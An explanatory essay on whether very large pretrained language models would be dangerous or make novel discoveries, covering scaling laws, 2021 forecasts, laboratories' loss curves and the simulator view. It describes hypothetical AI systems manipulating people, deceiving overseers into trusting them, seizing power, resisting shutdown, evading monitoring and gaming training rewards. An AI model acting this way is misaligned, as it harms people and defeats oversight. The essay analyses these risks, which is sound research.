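# Very large pretrained transformers: whether they would be dangerous, and whether they could make new scientific discoveries

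## The two questions and what is needed to follow them

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. In a stage called pretraining, developers feed the network a very large, fixed body of writing and adjust it until it predicts each piece of that writing well from the pieces before it. Nearly all language models use a network design called the transformer, which researchers at Google published in 2017 and which developers have found easy to enlarge.

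Companies normally train the network further to answer questions and carry out tasks before they sell access to it. Since about 2020, forecasters have disagreed about what would happen if a developer skipped this training and made the pretraining enormously larger instead. Would such a network be dangerous? Could it produce scientific results that did not appear in the text it learned from?

Danger and discovery are separate questions, though people tend to answer them together because both sound like questions about how powerful the network would get. A model that never discovers anything could still repeat a known recipe for a nerve agent, and a model could perhaps prove a new theorem without having any aims.

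### How pretraining works

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The network turns every token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers (GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, had 96). In each layer a mechanism called attention lets every position draw on the positions before it. Out of the last layer comes a score z for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

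p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Take the sentence "The ice melted in the sun", and suppose that each word is one token. A half-trained network might give the true words these probabilities (the figures are invented):

| Text so far | True next token | Probability | Loss (−ln p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | ice | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| The ice | melted | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| The ice melted | in | 0.20 | 1.61 |
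| The ice melted in | the | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| The ice melted in the | sun | 0.25 | 1.39 |

The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true token. The loss is close to zero when that probability is close to 1, and large when it is one in a thousand. The average loss over this sentence is 2.72. The exponential of the average loss is called the perplexity, and here it is about 15, which means the network did as badly as if it had been choosing among 15 equally likely tokens at each position.

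Training lowers the average loss. Suppose that at the last position the network gave a probability of 0.25 to "sun", the true token, 0.20 to "glass" and 0.15 to "heat", and spread the other 0.40 thinly over the rest of the vocabulary. The slope of the loss with respect to a token's score is the token's probability, with one subtracted if it is the true token. The slopes are therefore −0.75 for "sun", 0.20 for "glass" and 0.15 for "heat". Moving each score by a tenth of its slope in the opposite direction raises the probability of "sun" to about 0.27 and lowers the loss from 1.39 to 1.32.

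In a real network, the training program can change the scores only by changing the weights, the billions of numbers inside the layers that produce them. Backpropagation traces the error back through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to it. UT Austin's *How models are made* describes training as repeated blame assignment, in which the program adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, over trillions of tokens. This method of reducing the error in small steps is called gradient descent.

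Nobody has to label the training text, because it already contains the correct next token at each point. This partly explains why these networks are so large; *How did large language models get that way* attributes much of their size to the P ("pretrained") and the T ("transformer") in GPT. The text is also fixed, so no prediction during pretraining changes what comes afterwards. Whatever the network predicts after "The ice melted in the", the next token is "sun". A finished model writes text by drawing a token at random according to its probabilities, adding it to the end and running again, so its outputs do affect its later inputs.

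### Base models and the systems people use

A base model has only been pretrained. Given the line "What is the capital of Peru?", it may answer, or it may continue with four more quiz questions, because the web is full of quiz sheets. The chatbots and agents in everyday use have also gone through post-training. Developers show the model good answers to imitate, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own answers when they score well. Lecturers at UT Austin say that pretraining provides language, code patterns and broad associations, while post-training provides instruction following. Unlike training, prompting does not change the model's weights.

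Questions about pure pretraining matter even though none of the leading systems of 2026 is a base model, because post-training starts from the weights that pretraining produces. If a dangerous tendency is already in those weights, gentler post-training will not keep it out. If the tendency comes from reinforcement learning, developers could in principle get useful work out of plain predictors and skip that step. Discovery is similarly hard to attribute, because the systems that made mathematical discoveries in 2026 had both pretraining and post-training, and their successes alone don't show which was responsible.

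### Very large, agentic, dangerous, novel

For both questions, a very large model is a base model trained with far more computation than anyone has used so far. People have had quite different sizes in mind. GPT-3 took a little over 10^23 arithmetic operations (FLOP) to train. Some of the arguments concern training runs of around 10^29 FLOP, and the largest thought experiment goes to 10^35.

A system is agentic to the extent that it chooses its outputs over many steps for their effects on the world, in pursuit of a goal. A system can write fluently about goals without being agentic. For example, a base model continuing a spy novel can write a cunning spy, but the cunning belongs to the simulated character, and whether the network itself has a goal is a separate question.

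"Dangerous" means able to cause, or help cause, harm on a very large scale. Such harm could come from the model's own goals, from people who use the model to do harm, or from what it tells well-meaning people. All three come up in *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), a long written exchange. Rohin Shah is an alignment researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and is among the best-known pessimists about advanced AI.

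Yudkowsky's example of danger from a model's own goals was an imaginary system called Something Zero. It plays every video game, predicts text and images, solves puzzles and operates robots. It learns to plan from the games, and it learns from hundreds of terabytes of web text about people, whom Yudkowsky called "the Things That Generate Text". At some point it combines the two and starts to manipulate people to solve its other problems. The story is therefore about a system that has learned to plan as well as to predict text, and it doesn't forecast what a pure text predictor would do.

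A model without goals of its own can still be dangerous because of how people use it. Richard Ngo, an AI governance researcher who joined the exchange, thought plenty of people would be willing to do world-destroying things with narrow AI systems.

The danger from a model's output is harder to define. A system might only produce plans and leave people to carry them out. In Shah's summary of Yudkowsky's view, the plan itself is still dangerous, because if the search that produced it had the wrong target and people cannot understand the plan, carrying it out could kill everyone. Yudkowsky disliked the summary's description of the plan as having "no agent" behind it, but agreed that leaving execution to people gains little once the plans are powerful enough to save the world. Shah answered that a dangerous plan must be intricate enough to get past the people executing it, so the arrangement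 at least raises the level of intelligence at which disaster becomes possible. Shah's point has force for a base model of moderate ability, but weakens as the plans get longer.

A novel result is a true and checkable statement or method that is neither in the training text nor a routine restatement of it. Ngo and Yudkowsky drew roughly this distinction in another of the MIRI conversations of late 2021. Ngo imagined a future GPT that could hold its own in a debate with an economics professor. Yudkowsky asked whether it would be repeating points it had read on the internet or making good points that no economist had ever made. Repeating them would take only a good memory and some skill at paraphrase, and would have nothing to do with science. Ngo objected that new points are very hard to verify, and that most economics professors might fail the test too.

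Some results are also more novel than others. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts protein shapes that nobody knew before, and these count as novel results. Yudkowsky set a higher bar, which AlphaFold did not meet because it lacked the machinery to invent new concepts or do anything with them.

### What forecasters expected in 2021

In the conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky was "pretty sure" that GPT-4 would not start producing correct science papers. For a GPT-5 with the same architecture but more layers and more training, the answer was still "largely 'nope'". Yudkowsky thought science required a mixture of shallow steps, many middling ones and a few very deep ones, such as discarding the generalisations behind one's earlier questions or inventing a new way to represent a problem. Rearranging scientific sentences supplies the shallow steps, but Yudkowsky thought whole universities already produced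 those in bulk without making much progress.

Elsewhere Yudkowsky gave a reason based on how training works. To learn science from text, gradient descent would have to pick up very deep patterns in whatever generated the text, and he doubted that any "incremental pathway", a series of small steps that each improve the predictions a little, led to them. Humans had such a pathway. Mammals play around with spatial reasoning, hominids chipped flint, people fiddle with Lego, and the habits of causal investigation that grew out of this leave traces in what people write. Human readers can pick up those traces because they have the earlier steps behind them, which a network trained only on text lacks.

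Yudkowsky offered this as a conjecture about what training can find, and added that gradient descent might not work by increments at all. It might instead find lucky sub-networks ("lottery tickets") that were already in the random starting weights. The GPT-5 of the forecast was also more than a base model, since it had post-training on human judgements of its text. If the doubt was right about that system, it was also right about the base model underneath. But if a post-trained system does science, that refutes the forecast about such systems without settling whether a base model could do the same, especially if the system's rewards came from provably correct answers rather than human approval.

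Yudkowsky could imagine that he was wrong, and that a scientist could do skilful work by thinking 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour. Ngo predicted that shallow methods would work in mathematics, as they had in Go, and Yudkowsky also had the sense that mathematics was shallower than science. A new theorem from an AI system is therefore weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's view than a new branch of engineering would be.

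Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, asked what people could build if the algorithms of 2020 stayed the same but computers became a trillion times faster (12 orders of magnitude). One of Kokotajlo's five answers was a transformer nicknamed GPT-7, with 10^17 parameters, trained on 10^17 data points from the world's text, audio and video. The public writes a library of small routines on top of it, for checking facts, searching the web or clicking on links. Developers fine-tune GPT-7 on the library, and the routines call one another in a huge bureaucracy that breaks tasks into parts. Finally, 50,000 versions of the bureaucracy, each with an internet connection, run for 100 million calls apiece. The best ones reproduce, and the cycle repeats for 50,000 generations.

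Kokotajlo expected the resulting system to plan, understand its own strategic position, and be able to deceive people into thinking it trustworthy or harmless. It would probably also be able to gain power, and it would speed up AI research considerably. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that the five projects together would bring change on the scale of the industrial revolution. That figure does not apply to GPT-7 alone, because some of the projects, such as a simulated evolution of virtual creatures, had little to do with language models.

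Readers raised two objections. The first is that 10^35 operations are enough for the selection stage only if each call produces a single token; at a thousand tokens a call, the stage would need hundreds of times more. The second is that the selection stage is a separate project about as large as the training run, so its results would be little evidence of what the training run had achieved by itself. The second objection matters more here, because fine-tuning, a scaffold of routines and selection for performance all push towards agency, and a base model has had none of them. Kokotajlo did suggest a fair way to test such forecasts, which is to list the skills a dangerous planner needs, then ask whether the training rewards them and whether the model is big enough and trained for long enough to acquire them. For models trained only to predict, people disagree mostly about whether the training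 rewards those skills.

Yudkowsky was less worried than Kokotajlo that GPT would be dangerous. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a group chat from September 2021, an anonymous participant wrote that no amount of computing power, at least short of general intelligence, would make GPT "kill us all". Yudkowsky did not dispute this. He replied that GPT-3 "doesn't scale" and that a general AI would look more like MuZero, a DeepMind system that learns games by playing them and searches ahead for good moves. More pretraining did reliably lower GPT's loss, so he was probably referring to computing power at the time of use, which MuZero turns into deeper search. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher in the same chat, argued instead that large networks trained on big noisy data sets would be "uncontrolled and dangerous" if scaled up in their current form.

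These positions fill most of the possible combinations, though some of the fits are loose:

| Dangerous through scale? | Makes discoveries? | Nearest holder in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Kokotajlo, for the amplified GPT-7 |
| No | Yes | Ngo, as a possibility |
| No | No | Yudkowsky, for direct successors of GPT-3 |
| Yes | No | No clear holder; Omohundro held the part about danger |

Ngo's place in the table is based on his suggestion that scientific insight might come in flashes, from pattern-matching that has little to do with the insight's effects on the world. A system could then have these flashes without having goals. Yudkowsky called this model false. He argued that flashes of insight come to people who were looking in nonrandom places, with an intuition trained by past success and failure. He also asked, of a system that can think its way through an unfamiliar science, "why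 is it not also noticing that the world contains humans?"

Yudkowsky accepted that the two questions differ, but denied that their answers could differ for long. He argued that anything able to do deep science would be dangerous, and that GPT looked safe because it looked shallow. Ngo conceded that goal-directed effort probably describes human scientists better, but suspected that this is because evolution never optimised people much for science. In sport, where it did optimise them, a coach can choose what to practise while the player relies almost entirely on trained intuition.

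## What more pretraining compute buys

GPT looked shallow to Yudkowsky in 2021, and forecasters disagreed about whether a much larger training run would make it deeper. Although nobody has a formula for depth, researchers have one that predicts the loss of large runs well enough for developers to plan their spending with it.

### The scaling law

The formula is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the average loss per token on text that the network has not trained on. N is the number of parameters (weights), and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants, which researchers find by training many smaller networks and fitting the curve to the results. A/N^a is the error from having too few parameters, and B/D^b is the error from having seen too little text. The exponents a and b set how fast these errors shrink. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters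 and unlimited text.

Jared Kaplan and colleagues, working with OpenAI, published the first widely used scaling laws in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They found that the loss followed a power law, falling by about 16% with every tenfold increase in parameters, as long as there was enough text. Their equations set no lower limit on the loss, and implied that a developer with more compute should use most of it for a bigger network and comparatively little for more text.

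Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind disagreed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). After training more than 400 networks, they concluded that parameters and text should grow in proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. They then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat DeepMind's Gopher, which used about the same training compute but had four times the parameters and less than a quarter of the text. Their fitted value of E was 1.69.

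But the constants in that fit were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues extracted the data points from one of DeepMind's charts and refitted the equation. The published constants matched the points poorly, and the published error margins were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 training runs, but DeepMind probably did fewer than 500. The new fit gave E = 1.82, A = 482, a = 0.348, B = 2,085 and b = 0.366. The advice of 20 tokens per parameter still holds, and agrees better with the new constants than with the old ones.

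### A worked example

Take Chinchilla as the starting point and make both the network and its text ten times larger, three times over. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so each step costs a hundred times more compute. The corrected constants give:

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | A/N^a | B/D^b | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 6 × 10^23 | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.974 | 7.20 |
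| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 6 × 10^25 | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 | 6.59 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 6 × 10^27 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 1.848 | 6.34 |
| 70 trillion | 1,400 trillion | 6 × 10^29 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 1.831 | 6.24 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 1.817 | 6.15 |

The first hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.088, the second by 0.039 and the third by 0.017. Each increase removes a little over half of the remaining gap between the loss and its floor.

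The floor exists because earlier words do not fully determine later ones. One writer continues "The ice melted in the" with "sun" and another with "glass", and no amount of computation can reveal which writer this is. But E is extrapolated, and two teams working from the same training runs got 1.69 and 1.82. That difference is larger than the total improvement from the first hundredfold increase in compute. No one knows whether E is the true unpredictability of text, either. It might include patterns that this design of network can't learn at any size, so a network close to E may not have learned everything that can be learned from the text.

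The same calculation for Kokotajlo's imaginary GPT-7, with 10^17 parameters and 10^17 data points, gives a loss of 1.819, though it extrapolates the curve far beyond the runs it was fitted to. This loss is only 0.155 below that of Chinchilla, a 2022 model that few people feared. If pretraining alone makes GPT-7 dangerous or inventive, the abilities responsible must appear as the loss falls by that 0.155.

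### What a small fall in loss can contain

A large improvement in reasoning could produce only a small drop in loss, because the loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are easy or unimportant. Suppose that one token in 10,000 depends on real reasoning, such as the result of a calculation or the last line of a proof. If a network raises the probability it gives those tokens from 0.01 to 0.9, its loss on them falls by 4.5. The average loss over the whole text falls by only 0.00045, and slightly better prediction of commas could lower it by the same amount.

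A model's loss, or average prediction error, can be predictable even when its specific abilities are not. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is a well-known example. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI accurately forecast its final loss from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also forecast the pass rate on a set of programming problems. But on a test called hindsight neglect, which asks whether a bet was sensible given what the gambler knew at the time, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, and GPT-4 abruptly reversed the trend.

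Some apparent jumps in ability come from the way people score tests, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). If a calculation has 20 steps and one slip ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes correctly 12% of the time. At 95% per step, it finishes correctly 36% of the time, and at 99%, 82%. Steady improvement on single steps looks like a sudden jump when examiners mark only the final answer. This explains such jumps after they happen, but forecasting one also requires knowing how reliability on single steps depends on the average loss, which is different for every task.

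Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, gave the main argument for optimism about scale in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). A network first learns which letters are common, then spelling, then grammar, and each of these lowers the loss a great deal. After that, more and more of the remaining mistakes are ones that only understanding would prevent, such as losing track of who knows what in a story or getting a sum wrong. Fixing each of these lowers the loss by only a tiny fraction of a bit (the unit of loss when logarithms are taken to base 2), but no easier mistakes are left to fix. On this view, the last small reductions in loss are the valuable ones, so a flattening loss curve is no reason to expect abilities to level off.

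The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist doubted this in *Larger language models may disappoint you* (2021). The scaling law predicts how much a model's loss will fall, but not what the model will learn along the way. Abstract reasoning might emerge soon, or only when the loss is so close to its minimum that no affordable training run would get there. There is also plenty left to learn besides reasoning. The web contains an enormous number of facts about minor officials, match results and product codes, and memorising each one lowers the loss a little.

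Gwern's argument therefore depends on the order in which networks learn things. It requires that, at some size people can afford to train, reasoning becomes the easiest remaining way for a network to improve. GPT-4 is some evidence that this happens for some kinds of reasoning. In its technical report, the base model averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams and the post-trained version averaged 74.0%, so nearly all of the final model's performance on those questions came from pretraining. But exam questions have known answers, and the training text contains many similar questions, so the result is little evidence about the deep steps that Yudkowsky had in mind.

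### How large the runs have become

Our World in Data, using data from the research group Epoch AI, reported in December 2026 that training compute for notable models had grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. The highest estimate was for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 3,000 times the compute used for GPT-3. A run of 10^29 FLOP would use about a hundred times as much compute as Astra, and is a little over three years away if growth continues at that rate. Kokotajlo's figure of 10^35 FLOP is about a hundred million times Astra's.

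These figures overstate pretraining compute. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, they include fine-tuning, and Epoch often has to estimate them from the hardware a company used. About half of the notable models have no figure, and many of those are among the newest leading models.

Outsiders had also overestimated how much compute at least one company was using. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some of them much less. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he attributed much of the recent gain in ability to better algorithms. He also expected progress to speed up without much larger runs, as AI takes on more of the research into algorithms. The figure includes reinforcement learning, as the forum thread *backslashN's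 Shortform* (2026) points out, so pretraining alone took even less compute.

In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the economics of training, thought that Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, the top of Anthropic's range, were probably exceptions that had used more. Nesov assumed 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the first Fable 5 model, and guessed that methods that became available in 2026 make each operation about as useful as three were before. These are an outsider's estimates, but if they are roughly right, training with 10^29 FLOP would produce a more capable model each year, and the 2021 forecasts, which assumed fixed algorithms, understate what that much compute would produce now.

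### The supply of text

The scaling law assumes that there is always more text. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., Epoch AI, 2024) estimates that the usable stock of public text written by people is about 300 trillion tokens, with a wide margin of error, and that developers will be training on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens are enough to train a network of 15 trillion parameters, which would take about 3 × 10^28 FLOP. That is roughly 30 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Developers can also reuse text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that up to four passes over the same text are worth almost as much as fresh text, after which the benefit fades. Four passes would raise the limit to about 4 × 10^29 FLOP, so a pure text predictor of 10^29 FLOP is barely possible. A text-only GPT-7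 is not possible, because it would need more than 300 times the text that exists. Even Kokotajlo had to add audio and video.

The data shortage raises loss surprisingly little. With 300 trillion tokens, the data term of the corrected equation is only 0.011. Whether the shortage reduces ability much depends on what a model learns from the last hundredth of improvement in loss, which is still unknown.

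Developers can also train models on text that other models write. If they keep only text that passes a test, such as programs that run or proofs that a checker accepts, the test adds information that was not in the original human writing. A network trained on this text has still only predicted tokens, but it has learned from more than what people wrote.

### What the laboratories' own curves show

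AI companies kept their pretraining losses secret for years, until OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's curve on 22 November 2026. Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data; if so, pretraining loss is the main number to track.

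OpenAI measured the loss of 13 base models on a fixed set of code from its own software that was kept out of training. Code is more predictable than prose, so these losses are lower than Chinchilla's and can't be compared with them. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. GPT-3.5's perplexity was 2.7, equivalent to choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the 0.76 model's was 2.1.

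Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026, written for the testing organisation METR). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noticed that GPT-5.2 was barely better than GPT-4 at prediction, although it came out nearly three years later (*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). Except for GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period must have come from post-training.

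Better algorithms, or more code in the training text, are likelier causes of the steep part than scale. Compute grows only a few-fold in a year, and on the scaling law a few-fold increase does not produce a sudden sevenfold acceleration. The machine-learning writer Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the steep part as confirmation that pretraining never stopped improving, but wished that OpenAI had plotted the losses against training compute instead of dates. Some of the acceleration may not be real. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected a flaw in the measurement, and OpenAI admits that its set of test code is small. thezvi doubted that this explained the shape, but passed on a separate worry that the figures may not allow for the different vocabulary of tokens that OpenAI adopted with GPT-4o.

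GPT-4.5 is a better test of scale, because OpenAI released it in early 2025 as its largest model and did not give it the long reinforcement training of its reasoning models. The comparison comes from Anthropic, which combines many benchmarks into its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the numbers:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
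|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Compared with GPT-4o, the extra pretraining in GPT-4.5 lowered the loss by less than 0.03 and raised the index by 10 points. Gwern would have expected such a gain from a small fall in loss. But o3 gained 22 points with no change in loss, because OpenAI gave it a great deal of reinforcement learning. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet score 130, 133 and 140 with nearly identical losses.

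Results like these explain why the companies moved compute towards reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, at about the time that reasoning models appeared. It is harder to say how much compute has moved. A forum comment, *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, guessed that xAI had already used almost as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining for Grok 4, and warned that reinforcement learning can catch up with pretraining only once.

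The effects of pretraining and reinforcement learning can be separated in GPT-4.5 but not in the Mythos generation. Anthropic's curve ends with three internal models from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes a large drop in loss for the November model and a clear jump in ability over Claude Fable 5.2. These gains came in models that had both more or better pretraining and heavy reinforcement learning. Nesov suspects that some neighbouring points on both companies' curves are the same network at different stages of training. Anthropic delayed its next large run by six weeks over worries about AI improving itself, so the run had not started by early December.

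### The dispute over perplexity

Pachocki wanted to use the loss to help set limits on AI models. Laboratories would agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took the idea further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that laboratories would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

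A limit on loss, unlike a limit on training compute, accounts for better algorithms, at least when they improve pretraining. This is an advantage because, by McCandlish's account, much of the progress now comes from better algorithms.

Jared Kaplan, who led the scaling-law work of 2020 and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) published Anthropic's own curve and called the loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thought it had three faults as a basis for limits. First, it doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds, so a cap would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Second, it is easy to cheat. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan thinks a company could change its training so that the loss looks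 worse while the model stays just as strong, at almost no cost. Third, a cap on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers the more likely source of misaligned behaviour.

Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different text and in different units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. A common limit would require a shared test text that every company keeps out of its training data.

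Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than it seems about what the loss measures. Kaplan treats it as a rough lower bound on a model's ability, since post-training may add a great deal more. Pachocki's word "harness" allows for that too. They differ over how much of the final ability the pretrained model already had. Two numbers per model aren't enough to tell, because o3's 22 points could be new skill or skill that GPT-4o's base model already had but rarely showed.

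The figure of 0.76 is only suggestive evidence about discovery. It is the loss of the base model underneath a system that did mathematics. OpenAI has not reported what that base model could prove before post-training, and the table above shows how much two systems with the same base loss can differ. Nobody had named 0.76 in advance either. Yudkowsky, in a comment on the curve quoted by thezvi, said that no one on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The window from 0.70 to 0.68 is also only suggestive. It is a reasonable extrapolation from a handful of models, but it comes with no explanation of why mathematics should appear at one loss and something else at the next.

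According to Pachocki's essay, letting a model write out its reasoning does not lower its perplexity. This counts against Gwern's argument, because if the remaining errors were mostly ones that reasoning would fix, a model that reasoned before each prediction should make fewer of them. Perhaps the tokens that need reasoning are too rare to move the average on a small set of code, as in the example of one token in 10,000. Or perhaps models have learned to reason about questions but not about what a programmer will type next.

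The loss is an even weaker guide to danger. It is some guide to misuse, since a model that predicts text better has generally absorbed more of what people know, although a score on OpenAI's code is a poor measure of how much a model knows about pathogens. It gives no information about goals, because two networks could have the same loss even if only one of them has any. Experiments on how misbehaviour changes with the size of a base model therefore have to look at what the models write. Kaplan's evidence on this point concerns systems trained with reinforcement learning rather than base models. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this training, and 凤凰网科技 reports the company's finding that faulty ones helped cause some recent incidents. That is a reason to worry about post-training, but it doesn't show what a much larger base model would do without it.

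Kaplan would track a model's loss, its overall ability once training is complete, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. A developer can measure the last two only by giving the model tasks.

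## Why a pure predictor might have no goals at any size

The way pretraining computes a network's loss gives a reason to expect that a pure predictor has no goals, although the loss itself doesn't indicate what goals a network has. The same reason applies to networks of any size.

### What the loss rewards

For a training text made up of the tokens x_1 to x_T, pretraining minimises

L(θ) = −E_{x∼D} [ Σ_t ln p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) ]

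Here θ is the set of weights, and p_θ is the probability the network gives to the true token x_t after reading the tokens before it. E is the average over texts drawn from the training text D. This is the same loss as in the sentence about melting ice, except that it adds up the losses at each position instead of averaging them.

The weights affect the predictions p_θ but not the data D, because the training text is fixed. Whatever the network predicts, its next input is the true token, a practice called teacher forcing. So gradient descent can lower the loss only by raising the probability the network assigns to the tokens in the training text. A tendency to choose words for their effects would not lower the loss, because the network's predictions do not change the text that follows during training.

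A developer who uses reinforcement learning maximises something else:

J(θ) = E_{y∼p_θ} [ R(y) ]

Now y is a text that the model itself has written, often with replies from a user or a computer in between, and R(y) is its reward. The weights help determine which texts come up at all. The slope that training follows is

∇J(θ) = E_{y∼p_θ} [ R(y) Σ_t ∇ ln p_θ(y_t | y_1, …, y_{t−1}) ]

with the sum running over the tokens that the model wrote. A high reward makes all of them more probable, including any that helped only by changing what came next, such as a remark that won over the person giving the score.

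Suppose that after a certain sentence, half of all writers quote a famous nursery rhyme and the other half list telephone numbers. Suppose also that over the next 100 tokens, a good network has a total loss of 10 on the rhyme and 300 on the telephone numbers. When predicting which passage follows, a network that gives each option 50% has a loss of 0.69. A network that favoured the easier passage by giving the rhyme 99% would have an average loss of 2.31 there, and half of the texts would still continue with telephone numbers. Pretraining therefore pushes it back to 50%. But if a developer let the network write its own continuation and rewarded it for text that it found easy to predict, giving the rhyme 99% would cut the average later loss from 155 to about 13, so the network would learn to recite nursery rhymes.

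Some image generators do behave like this. In a GAN, a generator network produces pictures, and a second network tries to tell them from real ones. One GAN for anime characters always drew them in poses that hid their hands. Hands are hard to draw, and the generator controlled which pictures the second network judged.

The training text is fixed only within a single run. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* describes a loop between runs, in which a model finds a good way to explain a formula, its users repeat the explanation in papers and blogs, and the next model is trained on them. Over several generations of models, this loop could favour computations that influence what people write. This pressure is probably much weaker than that from reinforcement learning, and a developer could reduce it further by leaving recent text out of the training data.

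### Simulators and forklifts

If pretraining doesn't reward goals, something else must explain why base models write so well about people who have them. The best-known explanation is in *Simulators*, by the pseudonymous researcher janus (2022). It compares the network to the laws of physics, which govern everything that happens when a student sits an exam, although a wrong answer reflects only the student's knowledge. In the same way, the network is a rule for continuing text (the simulator), and the knowledge and aims belong to the characters in the text (the simulacra). The network can continue a scene between two characters with opposite aims. It may also write the villain's downfall or end the scene, even if that defeats a character's plan.

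The prediction orthogonality thesis, named by janus, is that a predictor can simulate agents with any objective and any level of skill up to its own limits. Better prediction does not have to make the simulated agents more successful. To predict a bad chess player well, for example, a network has to predict bad moves.

*Simulators* argues against the view, held by some people, that the network is an actor, an agent that cares only about playing its parts convincingly. An agent that valued accurate prediction, it says, should also try to make text more predictable, improve itself and avoid being switched off, and pretraining rewards none of these. The actor is an extra hypothesis, and janus had seen no evidence for it. That observation was about models like GPT-3, so it is weak evidence about a network trained with hundreds of thousands of times as much compute.

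Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, commented on the essay that readers had drawn confident and wrong conclusions from it, such as that a base model cannot have any awareness of its own situation. Habryka argued that a description of the training task doesn't tell you what happens inside the network. Rohin Shah defended the account as a rough way to predict behaviour, by working out what sort of real-world process most likely produced the text so far and expecting a base model to continue as that process would. But Shah agreed that any claim about the network's internal workings would be overconfident on this evidence. This is a large concession on the question of goals, because a goal of the network's own would be part of those workings.

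In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2023) argued that intelligence can be separate from goals, by comparing it to physical strength. Barak is much weaker than the strongwoman Olga Liashchuk, but would be stronger than her when driving a forklift, and the forklift has no goals of its own. A GPT could similarly supply intelligence to its user, whether a person or another AI system. Barak thought that if many agents can use the same GPT, a future with many competing powers is more likely than one with a single dominant AI, though not necessarily safer.

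Part of Barak's case was that almost all the compute behind the 2023 GPT models went into learning to continue sequences. That is still true of any base model by definition, but less true of the commercial systems of 2026, which have had far more reinforcement learning. The forklift comparison is also too generous to base models, because a forklift lifts whatever it can, whereas a base model produces realistic text, which may not be the best it can write. If the prompt reads like a muddled student's notes, the most likely continuation is muddled too.

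### Preparing for later tokens

People who accept the no-incentive argument often add that a predictor is "myopic", meaning that it works only on the next token. This is not quite right for a transformer, as the alignment researcher Alex Turner pointed out in a comment on janus's essay, and as janus had already acknowledged in a footnote.

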